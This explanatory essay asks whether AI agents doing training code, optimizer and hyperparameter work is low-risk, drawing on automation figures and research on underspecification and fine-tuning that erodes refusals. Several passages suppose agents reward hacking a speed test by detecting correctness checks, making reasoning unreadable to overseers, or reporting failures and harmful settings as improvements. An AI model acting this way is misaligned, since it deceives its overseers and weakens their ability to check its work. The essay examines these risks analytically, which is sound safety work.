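# Whether AI-automated engineering, hyperparameter search and architecture changes are actually low-risk

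## What development work is handed to AI systems, and why is it considered low-risk?

Automating AI research and development means using AI systems to do the scientific and engineering work that improves AI systems. At the start of 2025, this mostly meant engineers copying short pieces of code from a chat window. By late 2026, AI agents (language models that can run programs and pursue a task over many steps) were writing most of the production code at Anthropic, a leading developer. Agents there and at other companies also repaired research infrastructure and ran experiments.

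People still set research priorities and decide whether to release a model, while agents write training code, adjust its settings and try out changes to the model's design. Developers delegate this work partly because agents are good at it and partly because of the *low-risk assumption*, the view that developers can hand implementation, tuning and architecture work to AI because it does not affect a model's values or people's oversight of it. The assumption covers *engineering changes*, meaning any change to training code, serving code, settings or model design that nobody intends as a change to the values that training instills. It is wrong if these changes have serious *side effects*, meaning changes in the model's behavior, or in how easily people can oversee it, that whoever made the engineering change neither intended nor measured.

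### How developers build a language model

A language model is a very large mathematical function that takes in text and returns a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Its *architecture* is the function's structure, meaning its layers, the connections between them and the operations they perform. Today's frontier models all use some version of the Transformer, in which the model's representation of each token draws on the tokens before it. An architecture alone does nothing useful, because the information a model holds and how it behaves depend on its *weights*, billions of numbers inside the layers. These start out random, and training adjusts them.

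In pretraining, the model works through an enormous body of text and guesses each next token. The *loss* measures how badly it guessed. For a single token, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next. A probability of 0.9 costs about 0.1, a probability of 0.5 about 0.7, and a probability of 0.01 about 4.6. The training program averages this over many tokens and then works out, for every weight, how much the loss would rise if that weight rose slightly. This quantity is the gradient, and the *optimizer* is the rule that turns gradients into new weights. The plainest optimizer, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), computes

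new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient

and repeats the step a great many times. Adam, a common choice for language models, also keeps running averages of each weight's past gradients and uses them to give every weight its own step size. The learning rate is a *hyperparameter*, a setting that someone chooses before training, as opposed to a weight, which training finds. Batch size, the amount of text that goes into one update, is another.

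The UK government's *Frontier AI capabilities and risks discussion paper* notes that next-word prediction is enough to give a model sophisticated capabilities. Making the model a usable assistant takes more training. Developers first fine-tune it on a smaller set of examples of the conduct they want. They then use reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks, a grader scores each attempt, and the optimizer makes high-scoring behavior more likely. The grader may be a person, a program that runs tests, or another model. Developers usually introduce written principles for the model's conduct at these two stages, through the examples and the scores.

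The finished model is expensive to run, so engineers often compress it, for instance by storing each weight in fewer bits (quantization). In the last stage, serving, specialized software runs the model on many chips at once and answers users' requests.

None of this determines a unique result. For example, the line y = x passes through the points (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3), and so does the curve y = x + (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3). Both have zero error on the data, but at x = 4 the line gives 4 and the curve gives 10. A training setup's *inductive bias* is its tendency to pick one solution over others that fit the training data equally well. Architecture, optimizer and hyperparameters all contribute to it. For a language model, the differences that matter most here are in *alignment properties*, traits that affect whether the model does what people intend, such as honesty, refusal of harmful requests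 or not gaming its grader. The pretraining loss contains no term for any of them.

### What agents do at each stage

The fullest public account from inside a developer is Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which Marina Favaro and Jack Clark published through the Anthropic Institute in June 2026. As of May, the company's model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into its codebase, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though Favaro and Clark warn that lines of code almost certainly overstate the productivity gain.

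OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August 2026, agents in the company's research organization put in 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labor. When OpenAI sorted the agents' output by type of work, research and infrastructure code dominated in January, while technical help and the monitoring of training runs grew notably by August. High-level planning was a minimal share throughout.

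Researchers had expected roughly this split. Owen (2024), in *Automation of AI R&D*, interviewed eight AI researchers and engineers for the research group Epoch AI. They disagreed widely about pace, but all expected automation over the next five years to concentrate on implementation, such as coding and debugging, rather than on forming hypotheses or analyzing results. Owen's chart of tasks places "trying an architectural change" in the easier-to-automate group, beside writing code and creating a dataset. Once someone has had the idea, a new kind of layer takes a modest amount of code. The chart covers only how easily that work can be automated, not how the new layer might affect the model's conduct.

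The clearest figures for pretraining come from a speed test in which Anthropic gives each new Claude model the code that trains a small AI model and asks for the fastest version that still passes the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. These multiples depend on how slow the starting code is, and Anthropic says not to read them as speedups of real training runs. In March 2026, Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, released autoresearch, a small open-source project that lets hobbyists run a similar loop. An agent edits the script that trains a small language model, trains for five minutes, keeps the edit if the loss on unseen text has fallen, and repeats the process overnight. It can change the architecture, the optimizer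 or any hyperparameter.

Developers also hand AI systems work in the stages of development that shape a model's behavior. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers et al., 2026) reports on a closed workshop that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) held in July 2025. One participant, who worked at a frontier company, was using internal AI tools to generate around a thousand new RL environments (practice tasks for training future models), far more than he could have made himself. Developers also use language models as judges on a massive scale when filtering training data, grading solutions and doing safety training.

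Agents are much weaker at writing inference and serving code than at monitoring training runs. In its second *Research acceleration* report, published in November 2026, OpenAI estimated that agents completed 79% of the monitoring work without human help but only 25% of the inference and serving work, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). Across all tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the estimated rate of success without help doubled from 23% in March to 46% in October.

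It is harder to say how much this speeds up AI development. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic and published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimates that since October 2025 the company's models have been improving on well-specified tasks at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8 (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). The figure drops to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models, and METR tentatively credits AI with about 80% of the current acceleration (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

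In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, estimates what a doubling would imply for research labor. Cotra treats a model's capability as training computing power multiplied by "compute multipliers", the improvements in algorithms and architectures that get more out of the same computing power. Because the two multiply, their growth rates add. If the combined rate doubles while computing power keeps growing at its old rate, the multipliers must grow more than twice as fast, perhaps 2.5 to 3 times. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty. Finding multipliers takes both labor and computing power for experiments. If the two count equally, progress is proportional to the square root of labor, so the labor input must rise by the square of 2 to 3, or 4 to 9 times. Since good ideas also get harder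 to find as researchers use up the easy ones, Cotra's final estimate is about tenfold, which Cotra calls very uncertain.

Compute multipliers are mostly engineering changes. If Cotra's estimate is roughly right, developers are adopting these changes two or three times as fast as before, while the number of people who could review them is growing at the same rate as before.

### The four premises

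The low-risk assumption is a reconstruction from how developers divide and describe the work. It takes four premises to make the argument go through:

1. A model's values come from its training data, its rewards and its written specifications.
2. Engineering results are measurable.
3. People can undo bad changes.
4. People review what matters.

The companies and researchers discussed here each rely on part of this, so it would be unfair to attribute all of it to any one of them.

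The premise that engineering doesn't affect a model's values seems to be the one people are most inclined to leave unstated. Owen ranks tasks by how easily AI could do them, and Toner and colleagues divide them between research scientists and research engineers. Neither scheme includes how much a task shapes the model's character. This omission isn't a claim that engineering has no such effect, and several attendees at the CSET workshop worried that unwanted goals might emerge accidentally in training. Still, the premise is appealing because optimizer code doesn't mention values such as honesty. Every gradient comes from some piece of data or some reward, and the optimizer only determines how the weights change in response.

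Even if this is true, it covers little of the delegated work. Toner and colleagues list "building simulation environments" and "collecting and generating datasets" among the engineer's tasks, and according to the premise, environments and datasets are what shape values. An environment that teaches programming has a reward too, and if its tests are easy to fool, training in it rewards fooling them, whatever its builder intended.

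The sources more explicitly support the idea that this work is low-risk because its results can be measured. In Anthropic's speed test, the company fixes the goal and the success metrics in advance. Owen's chart gives "easier to verify, so reliability is less crucial" as a reason for automating debugging. A forum post, *The low hanging fruit of AI self improvement*, puts "possibly hyperparameter search" among the tasks "where we can see the results quickly". This is reasonable, since a program either runs faster or does not, but the engineer is measuring a *proxy metric*, a score that stands in for everything people want from the model, and a real gain on the proxy may not carry over to those wider goals. In April 2026 Anthropic had a team of Claude agents work on how a weaker model might supervise a stronger one. In about a week, two human researchers closed 23% of the gap between the weak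 supervisor's own performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. The agents closed 97% over 800 cumulative hours, using roughly $18,000 of computing, but the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

An incident at Anthropic is a favorable example for the argument that engineering mistakes are reversible. A routine upgrade began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude little more than some text and access to the cluster, and in about two hours Claude traced the crashes to one obscure debugging flag, reproduced them and confirmed a fix, which would normally have taken two to three days. If most engineering mistakes are like this one, delegating work to AI may even make them faster to repair.

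A team will only undo a harmful change if it notices the harm, which is easier when the change causes a crash. Weights are also harder to revert than code. An engineer can restore last week's learning rate in a minute, but the new rate has affected every weight that training has updated since the change. The only sure way to undo this is to load an earlier copy of the model and repeat the training. Late in a large run this is expensive, so a team would want strong evidence of harm before doing it.

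Developers are most explicit about human review. OpenAI wrote in September 2026 that people at the company "decide whether to scale, pause, or deploy systems", set priorities and judge results. It repeated in November that "humans are still central to AI development" (Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*). The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), in its *Technical primer* of November 2026, similarly describes an industry in which agents write and run code, fix infrastructure and carry out experiments, while people set the priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

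These statements cover goals and large decisions. They don't guarantee that a person reads each change, which is getting harder to do at Anthropic. Favaro and Clark write that "human code review has become a new bottleneck", and an automated Claude reviewer now reads proposed changes before they merge. Toner and colleagues had expected more automation to leave people with fewer legible outputs and less time to review them, under competitive pressure to move fast. Checking whether delegation works is also partly automated. Anthropic uses a Claude model to judge whether its coding sessions succeeded, and OpenAI uses an AI classifier for the same purpose.

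### The assumption at its strongest

A careful defender could argue that engineering by AI agents is acceptable if it is no riskier than the same work done by people, even if it is not harmless. Human engineers have always swapped optimizers and redesigned layers, usually without testing how each change affects honesty. The agents seem to compare reasonably well. Many of Anthropic's staff consider Claude's code roughly equal in quality to their colleagues' code. In a retrospective analysis, the automated reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the company's chat service before they reached users, bugs that skilled people had missed.

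Engineering work is also considered low-risk because a side effect that enters in pretraining has to survive fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and whatever tests the developer runs before release, and people deliberately work on the model's values at those stages. Researchers have limited time, and the hours they spend on an agent's speedup are taken from work on the reward function. OpenAI adds that automated research could help solve alignment, in which case excessive caution about engineering would itself reduce safety.

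Outside evaluators give some support to the claim that this work is low-risk. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had crossed the company's early warning threshold. This assessment covers only those models at that time and does not isolate the effect of engineering changes.

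The defensible version of the low-risk claim is that the side effects of engineering that remain after later training and testing are small compared with the effects of data and rewards, so people should focus their limited review on data and rewards. Evidence could show this to be wrong.

### Three ways it could fail

An engineering change could alter what the model learns. Two learning rates might bring a model to the same loss with different weights, and the two resulting models might answer every test question alike but differ on a kind of request that no test includes, as the line and the curve do at x = 4. This would contradict the premise about values, since the data and rewards were identical. The tests would also not detect it, because the score would not change. Whether this happens in real language models, and enough to matter, is an empirical question.

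A change could also affect what overseers can see without changing how the model behaves. Overseers often read a model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning text it writes before its answer, and use *interpretability* methods for studying what a network's internal parts compute. Suppose an agent finds a design that runs faster because the model passes along its intermediate reasoning as lists of numbers instead of text. Every benchmark score might hold steady, but overseers could no longer read that reasoning, and they would be slower to notice if the model's behavior later worsened. Behavioral tests alone would not catch this loss, so someone also has to check that the oversight tools still work on the new design.

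The remaining possible source of risk is the agent itself rather than the change it was asked to make. Correct serving code may be perfectly safe, but OpenAI's agents produce it unaided only a quarter of the time, and some of their failures may look like successes. An agent may also engage in *reward hacking*, improving its score by exploiting a flaw in the grading instead of doing the intended task. In a speed test like Anthropic's, that could mean writing code that does the full computation only when it detects the correctness checks. Anthropic does not report that Claude did this. Still, a metric fixed in advance is not a complete safeguard, because an agent that searches hard for a higher number will tend to find flaws in the measurement along with real improvements, and both can appear on a chart as the same large speedup.

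## Can models that score equally well in training behave differently elsewhere?

The straight line and the cubic curve in the earlier example passed through the same three points but had different values at x = 4. Machine learning researchers call this *underspecification*. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) defines a training pipeline as underspecified when it can return many models with equally strong scores on held-out data. Held-out data comes from the same source as the training data but is not used to train the model.

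A neural network usually has far more weights than it needs to fit its data, so many weight settings fit about equally well. Training finds one of them, depending on the setup's inductive bias and on chance, through the random starting weights and the order of the examples. The low-risk assumption can still hold if these settings produce nearly the same behavior on all inputs, or if they differ only in ways that don't matter to anyone.

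### One training example, three optimizers

Suppose a model has two weights and predicts w1·x1 + w2·x2 for an input (x1, x2). It has one training example, the input (1, 2) with the correct answer 2. A perfect fit requires

w1 + 2·w2 = 2

and infinitely many pairs of weights satisfy this. Training starts from (0, 0), where the model predicts 0 and the error (prediction minus correct answer) is −2. If the loss is half the squared error, the gradient is the error times (1, 2), or (−2, −4) at the start. The gradient shrinks as the fit improves, but its second part stays twice as large as its first, and both stay negative. The three optimizers below all work from these gradients, with steps small enough not to overshoot.

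Gradient descent subtracts a multiple of the gradient, so w2 always grows twice as fast as w1 and the weights have the form (t, 2t). The fit is perfect when t + 4t = 2, which gives t = 0.4 and weights of (0.4, 0.8).

Sign descent uses only the sign of each part of the gradient and moves every weight by the same amount. The weights have the form (t, t), so 3t = 2 and training ends at (2/3, 2/3). Adam is a similar method that divides a running average of each weight's gradient by the square root of a running average of the squared gradient. Without the averaging, it would divide each gradient by its absolute value, leaving only +1 or −1.

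Greedy coordinate descent changes only the weight with the largest gradient. Here that weight is always w2, so w1 stays at 0 and training ends at (0, 1).

Each optimizer has found the smallest perfect fit, but by a different measure of size, or *norm*. Gradient descent minimizes the l2 norm, the straight-line distance from zero, because it moves at right angles to the line of perfect fits. Sign descent minimizes the l∞ norm, the size of the largest weight. If no weight exceeds m, then w1 + 2·w2 is at most 3m, so reaching 2 requires m to be at least 2/3. Coordinate descent minimizes the l1 norm, the sum of the weights' sizes. A unit of w2 adds twice as much to the prediction as a unit of w1, so the smallest fit by this norm uses only w2.

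| Optimizer | Final weights | Norm it minimizes | Prediction for (1, 2) | Prediction for (3, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | (0.4, 0.8) | l2 | 2 | 1.2 |
| Sign descent | (2/3, 2/3) | l∞ | 2 | 2 |
| Greedy coordinate descent | (0, 1) | l1 | 2 | 0 |

More testing of the usual kind would not reveal a difference between these models. If the second number is twice the first in every example the developer collects, as in (2, 4) or (0.5, 1), all three models give the same answer on every example. They give different answers on (3, 0), and the data don't determine which answer is right.

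*The Geometry of Sign Gradient Descent* (2020) describes all three methods as steepest descent, in which each takes the step that lowers the loss fastest for its size, and they differ only in how they measure that size. *The Implicit Bias of Steepest Descent with Mini-batch Stochastic Gradient* (2026) describes Muon, a newer optimizer for large models, as steepest descent under the spectral norm, which measures the size of a whole matrix.

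However, an optimizer does not always reach the solution that is closest to its starting point in its own norm. *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry* (Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues, 2018) proves that for linear models with a squared loss, gradient descent reaches the perfect fit nearest its starting point, whatever the learning rate or batch size. Steepest descent under other norms has no such guarantee. In a counterexample with three weights and two data points, the final weights depended on the learning rate, and even infinitely small steps did not lead to the nearest perfect fit. So a hyperparameter that seems to control only training speed can also change which solution the model reaches. For a common type of classification loss, the paper proves that steepest descent under any norm tends toward the boundary that separates the classes by the widest margin in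 that norm.

### Repeating the same training run

Nobody can list all the weight settings that fit a large dataset, so D'Amour and colleagues sampled them by training the same network many times. They changed only the random seed, which determines the program's random choices, such as the starting weights. They then gave the trained copies *stress tests*, which use inputs that ordinary held-out data lacks.

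Fifty copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, averaged 75.9% accuracy on ordinary test photographs, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the photographs, average accuracy fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on ordinary photographs gave little indication of its accuracy on corrupted ones. Using a larger classifier with much more pretraining data did not simply remove the problem. Its copies varied less on pixelated images (0.8 points) but more on images with altered contrast (1.9 points, against 0.8 for ResNet-50).

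They ran a similar test on BERT, an early language model with 340 million weights. They pretrained it five times and fine-tuned each version 20 times, producing 100 models that work out which noun a pronoun refers to. All of them scored between 96.0% and 96.5%. They then measured how much each model relied on gender when linking pronouns to professions, and compared this with the share of women in each profession in US employment statistics. The correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. For models that rated the similarity of two sentences, it ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. This is the paper's closest result to an alignment property. A developer might well care how much a model relies on gender stereotypes, and the task score would not show it.

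These results count against the premise that values come only from data and rewards, since the data was identical. But a defender of the low-risk assumption can reasonably reply that if the seed alone causes this variation, it will occur whether a person or an agent does the engineering, and even if nobody changes the setup. An engineering change adds this kind of risk only if it changes the model's behavior more than a rerun would.

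### Changing only the optimizer

Cortesi, Crippa and colleagues (2026) made that comparison in *Same Error, Different Function*. Their networks forecast how much each S&P 500 stock's price would fluctuate the next day, given its record over the previous 100 days. They trained each of four architectures with SGD, Adam and Muon, using 13 seeds per combination, and evaluated the networks on 564,795 held-out observations. Of the 66 pairs of combinations, 59 showed no statistically detectable difference in error.

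They then retrained every combination with the same starting weights and data order, so that only the optimizer differed. In 11 of 12 comparisons, the two optimizers' forecasts differed 1.3 to 7.8 times as much as forecasts from repeated runs of either one. The forecasts differed by 5% to 17% of the typical forecast error, while the models' error levels differed by less than 0.7% of it. When the researchers built portfolios from the forecasts, the amount of trading varied by up to 58%, even though risk-adjusted returns were similar.

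The only exception was the Transformer trained with Adam or Muon, where switching optimizers changed the forecasts no more than a rerun did. This is probably the most relevant of the 12 comparisons for language models. Stock data is so noisy that it leaves much of a model's behavior undetermined, and a simple linear formula had a lower average error than any of the networks. Cortesi and colleagues note that in vision and language, changing the optimizer often changes the test score too, so the difference is less likely to go unnoticed.

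Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, studied why the Muon optimizer's speed might come with a change in what a network learns. Muon has spread quickly because it trains faster, and DeepSeek used it for its V4 model. The update to a weight matrix is a sum of separate directions, each with its own strength. Muon sets all the strengths to roughly 1, so weak patterns in the data change the weights as fast as strong ones. In a simple two-layer linear network, gradient descent learns the patterns one at a time, starting with the strongest, while a simplified version of Muon learns them all at once. This saves time, but the network no longer passes through a series of simpler solutions.

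In one experiment, a small network had to map four numbers to four fixed outputs. It could receive a number through any of seven input channels and return the answer through any of seven output channels, with a shared layer in between. Training covered only 14 of the 49 pairings of input and output channels. Networks trained with SGD and with the simplified Muon both fit the training data perfectly. The SGD network also gave the right answers on the other 35 pairings, but the Muon network mostly did not. The Muon network had memorized the training pairings separately instead of finding the rule they shared.

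The same thing happened with the full Muon in a two-layer Transformer that learned to count around a circle of eight numbers. The training data included only steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 and −3. When tested on steps of −2, the SGD-trained model did nearly as well as on steps of 2, but the Muon-trained model did poorly.

SGD did not always do better. In another test, each handwritten digit came with one lit pixel whose position also indicated the digit, and the researchers tested the network on digits without the pixel. SGD did better when the pixel was dim. When the pixel was bright, it became the strongest pattern, so the network trained with SGD relied on it and Muon did better. These results don't show that one optimizer is safe and the other is not, because the effect depends on the data. This also makes the effect hard to predict from the optimizer's code.

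All of these networks are tiny, and the authors leave open whether the results hold for larger ones. They also point out that nobody yet knows how to train large models stably with SGD. A developer is more likely to be choosing between Adam and Muon, and most of these experiments do not address that choice directly.

### Forgetting earlier training

An optimizer can also affect how much a network retains of its earlier learning. In *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This*, Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025) compared Adam, which scales the step for each weight separately, with Shampoo, which also accounts for how changing one weight affects the gradients of others. Pascanu and colleagues expected Shampoo to make fewer unnecessary changes to the weights, so that each task would take up less of the network and later tasks would overwrite less of what it had learned.

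Researchers trained networks with one hidden layer on three tasks in sequence, each using the same handwritten digits with the pixels scrambled in a different way. They compared three optimizers, SGD, AdamW (a common variant of Adam) and Shampoo, starting from identical weights, tuning each optimizer separately and repeating the experiment with ten seeds. After the third task, Shampoo had the best average accuracy across all three. In the network with 100 hidden units, Shampoo also produced internal representations with a lower effective rank, meaning that they varied along fewer independent directions.

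In a second test, a two-layer network learned the digits in pairs, first 0 and 1, then 2 and 3, and so on, without returning to earlier pairs. After training with Adam, it was accurate only on the last pair. After training with Shampoo, it kept some of its accuracy on the earlier pairs. Lowering Adam's learning rate did not eliminate this difference.

Pascanu and colleagues describe these examples as closer to thought experiments than to a new method, and the networks are again very small. But language models also learn in stages. Although the experiments do not test this, if a new optimizer changes how much a model retains from one stage after the next, it could change how much of its earlier training in good conduct remains, even if the examples and rewards stay the same.

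More broadly, the paper criticizes researchers for judging optimizers almost entirely by how quickly they reduce the loss. Agents that search for faster training code use the same criterion. Karpathy's autoresearch loop, for instance, cannot detect a difference in forgetting.

### Starting weights and learning rates

In the two-weight example, the result also depends on the starting point. From (1, 0) instead of (0, 0), gradient descent ends at (1.2, 0.4), which is also a perfect fit but predicts 3.6 for the input (3, 0). Longer training would not remove this difference, because the gradient is zero at every perfect fit. Weight decay would nearly remove it by shrinking all the weights slightly at each step. A small amount draws the weights along the line of perfect fits until they are close to (0.4, 0.8), wherever they started.

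In *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) found much the same pattern in real image classifiers. They trained nine-layer networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and varied the scale of the random starting weights from 0.1 to 2.5. With SGD at a low learning rate and a batch size of 128, every version fit more than 99.5% of the training images, but test accuracy fell from 85.0% at the smallest starting scale to 58.6% at the largest. Extending training from 300 to 5,000 epochs (passes through the data) hardly changed the spread.

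Under the same conditions, the spread was only 4.3 points with Adam and 4.0 with Muon. A higher learning rate, momentum, weight decay and the usual random alterations to the training images together reduced SGD's spread across starting scales to zero and raised its accuracy to 94.2%. Das and colleagues conclude that sensitivity to the starting weights depends on the whole training recipe, not just the optimizer.

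This is fairly good news for the low-risk assumption, since the recipes engineers already prefer for accuracy removed this source of variation. The differences also appeared on ordinary test images, where an engineer would notice them. But the study shows that individual settings interact. An agent that lowers the learning rate or drops weight decay may bring back a dependence that the old recipe had suppressed, and an engineer couldn't detect this from training accuracy, which would still be perfect.

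Learning rate may still be a safer setting to delegate than the form of the optimizer itself. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Implicit Bias*, compared training runs at equal training loss instead of after equal time. In controlled tests on synthetic data, most of the effect of the learning rate then disappeared, which suggests that it had mainly changed how far training had progressed. They also varied an exponent p in an update rule like Adam's:

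step = −learning rate × average gradient / (average squared gradient)^p

(leaving out a small constant that prevents division by zero). At p = 0 every weight has the same scaling, and p = 1/2 gives roughly Adam. The differences p made to the internal updates persisted at equal loss. On CIFAR-100, a harder set of photographs, a larger p reduced the loss on most images but could increase it on the worst ones, and it changed which images were hardest. An average would hide much of this, which matters to a developer concerned about rare but serious failures.

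### The case that the optimizer hardly matters

Some theorists think the optimizer contributes little to generalization, because most weight settings that fit the data already generalize well. On this view, the architecture creates the bias toward good solutions, and almost any search method that fits the data will find one.

*Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues, 2020) provides the most detailed evidence. If you repeatedly drew a network's weights at random and kept only the draws that classify every training example correctly, you would get some functions far more often than others. Mingard and colleagues asked whether SGD finds the same functions with the same frequencies. Random drawing would take impossibly long with thousands of training examples, so they estimated its results with Gaussian processes, which approximate very wide random networks.

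In their main experiment, the researchers trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units to sort 10,000 images of handwritten digits into odd and even. They trained it with SGD a million times from different starting weights and recorded its answers on 100 test images. There are 2^100, or about 10^30, possible sets of answers, and the network is flexible enough to produce any of them while fitting the training data. Yet the same few tens of sets accounted for 90% of the SGD runs and 90% of the random draws. The estimated frequencies of each set under the two methods usually agreed to within a factor of ten. Average test error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for the random draws. The researchers found similar agreement with Adam and other optimizers, and with other architectures on pictures of clothing and on film reviews.

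In *Loss Landscapes are All You Need* (2023), Chiang, Ni and colleagues trained a small image classifier by guessing. They redrew all its weights uniformly between −1 and 1 until the network fit its training set. The classifier had more than 10,000 weights, and the training sets held only 2 to 32 images from two classes. On 10,000 test images, the guessed networks were about as accurate as networks trained with SGD that had similar training loss. Without matching for loss, SGD would have looked much better, because most of the guessed networks had a higher loss. For larger training sets, they replaced guessing with other gradient-free searches and again found similar accuracy. They consider this evidence less direct, because such searches do not sample the possible weights evenly.

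*Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, a later theoretical paper from 2025, analyzes matrix factorization, a standard simplified model of a neural network. It proves that guessing generalizes worse as the network gets wider, eventually doing worse than gradient descent, but generalizes better as the network gets deeper.

Even if guessing worked equally well at every size, that wouldn't show how networks behave on inputs unlike their training data, which is what matters for engineering changes. Mingard et al. and Chiang et al. wanted to explain why networks do well on new examples of the kind they trained on, and that is what they tested. In Mingard et al.'s experiments, two networks count as the same function if they agree on the 100 ordinary test images, whatever they would do with any other input. Mingard et al. also report small but measurable differences between optimizers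 that depend on the hyperparameters.

The two-weight model shows how both sides can be right. Suppose we draw w1 and w2 at random from a standard normal distribution and keep only the pairs that fit w1 + 2·w2 = 2. Their average is (0.4, 0.8), the same point gradient descent reaches. Every pair also gives the correct answer, 4, for the input (2, 4), so the search method makes no difference on familiar inputs. For the input (3, 0), however, their predictions average 1.2 with a standard deviation of about 2.7.

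## Do optimizer and reinforcement-learning settings change how safely a language model behaves?

In the two-weight example, the three optimizers agreed on every input that resembled the training data and disagreed on (3, 0). Fine-tuning a chat model on harmless examples is similar, because those examples don't determine how the model should respond to a request for help with fraud or malware. The model learned to refuse such requests in earlier training, but each new update can weaken that learning, and the run's settings determine the number and size of the updates.

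### Fine-tuning on harmless data

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, measured this loss in Llama-2-7b-Chat, a small chat model that Meta had trained to refuse harmful requests. They fine-tuned it on Alpaca, a public set of about 50,000 ordinary instructions and answers, following the official recipe of one pass through the data, a learning rate of 0.00002 and a batch size of 128. They tested the model on 330 harmful instructions before and after fine-tuning, and GPT-4 rated each response from 1 to 5, with 5 being the most harmful. The share of responses rated 5 rose from 0.3% to 16.1%.

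Qi and colleagues also tried a higher learning rate, 0.00005, and batch sizes of 64, 32 and 16. With the same data, higher learning rates and smaller batches generally made the model more harmful. They suggest that larger and less stable updates moved the weights further from where safety training had left them.

Reducing the batch size and raising the learning rate both increase how far fine-tuning can move a model's weights. The optimizer used here, AdamW, moves each weight by at most roughly the learning rate in one update. A single pass through Alpaca takes about 390 updates at a batch size of 128 and about 3,100 at a batch size of 16. A weight that moved in the same direction every time could therefore move about 0.008 under the official recipe and about 0.16, or 20 times as far, with the smallest batch and the higher learning rate. Real weights change direction, and most runs lower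 the learning rate during training, so the true ratio would be different. Still, an engineer could change both numbers in a configuration file without thinking of either as a safety setting.

Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, drew a more hopeful conclusion from the same sensitivity, that better training settings can make a fine-tuned model safer. They fine-tuned the same Llama-2 model on Dolly, another harmless instruction dataset, and counted a response to a harmful prompt as unsafe if it contained none of a list of refusal phrases. With poorly chosen settings, 15.96% of responses were unsafe. Adjusting the learning rate, batch size, number of passes through the data and gradient accumulation (adding up the gradients from several batches before each update) reduced this to 4.62%. The model remained about as useful on a standard instruction-following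 test.

At a lower learning rate, extra passes through the data reduced unsafe responses from 15.56% to 8.56%, so longer training did not necessarily make the model less safe. At a high learning rate, the model became less safe early in training and remained so. Kim and colleagues think that safety training leaves a model in a "safety basin", a region of weight settings that all retain the safe behavior, and that large, noisy steps move the model out of that region.

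They also tested a way to hold the model near its starting point. Alongside the weights that training was changing, they kept a running average:

new average = η × old average + (1 − η) × current weights

The average starts at the original model's weights and moves slowly when η is close to 1. Using the averaged weights as the finished model reduced unsafe responses to about 2.7%, without adding any safety examples.

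These results contradict the premise that a model's values come only from its data, rewards and specifications, since the data was the same in the good and bad runs. But they could also support the low-risk assumption. If settings can protect a model's safety training without making the model less useful, an agent that tunes them well might leave the model safer than a hurried engineer would.

Whether an agent does so depends on the score it is trying to improve. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *DataRx*, fine-tuned three somewhat newer models, Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B, on seven specific tasks at learning rates of 0.00002 and 0.0002. At the higher rate, all three models complied with a considerably larger share of harmful prompts on most of the tasks. The higher rate also gave better accuracy on most of the tasks. An agent searching for the learning rate with the best task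 score would therefore often have chosen the more harmful model and reported an improvement.

How safe the models were to begin with also mattered. Before any fine-tuning, Mistral complied with 65.5% of the harmful prompts in one benchmark, compared with 12.75% for Llama and 9.5% for Qwen, and it got substantially worse even at the lower learning rate. Earlier research had concluded that well-meaning users were unlikely to produce a harmful model through this kind of task-specific training. Zhang and colleagues suspect that those studies used cautious learning rates and models with stronger safety training. If so, a setting found harmless on one model may make another less safe.

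The training data still made a larger difference than the settings in some of these comparisons. When Kim and colleagues replaced Dolly with an equally large sample of ORCA, a third harmless dataset, unsafe responses fell to zero and the model became more useful. They could not fully explain why. ORCA resembled a safety dataset slightly more than the others did, but its similarity score was only 0.013, where the maximum is 1. Qi and colleagues, by contrast, raised Llama-2's rate of highly harmful responses to 80% with only 100 openly harmful examples.

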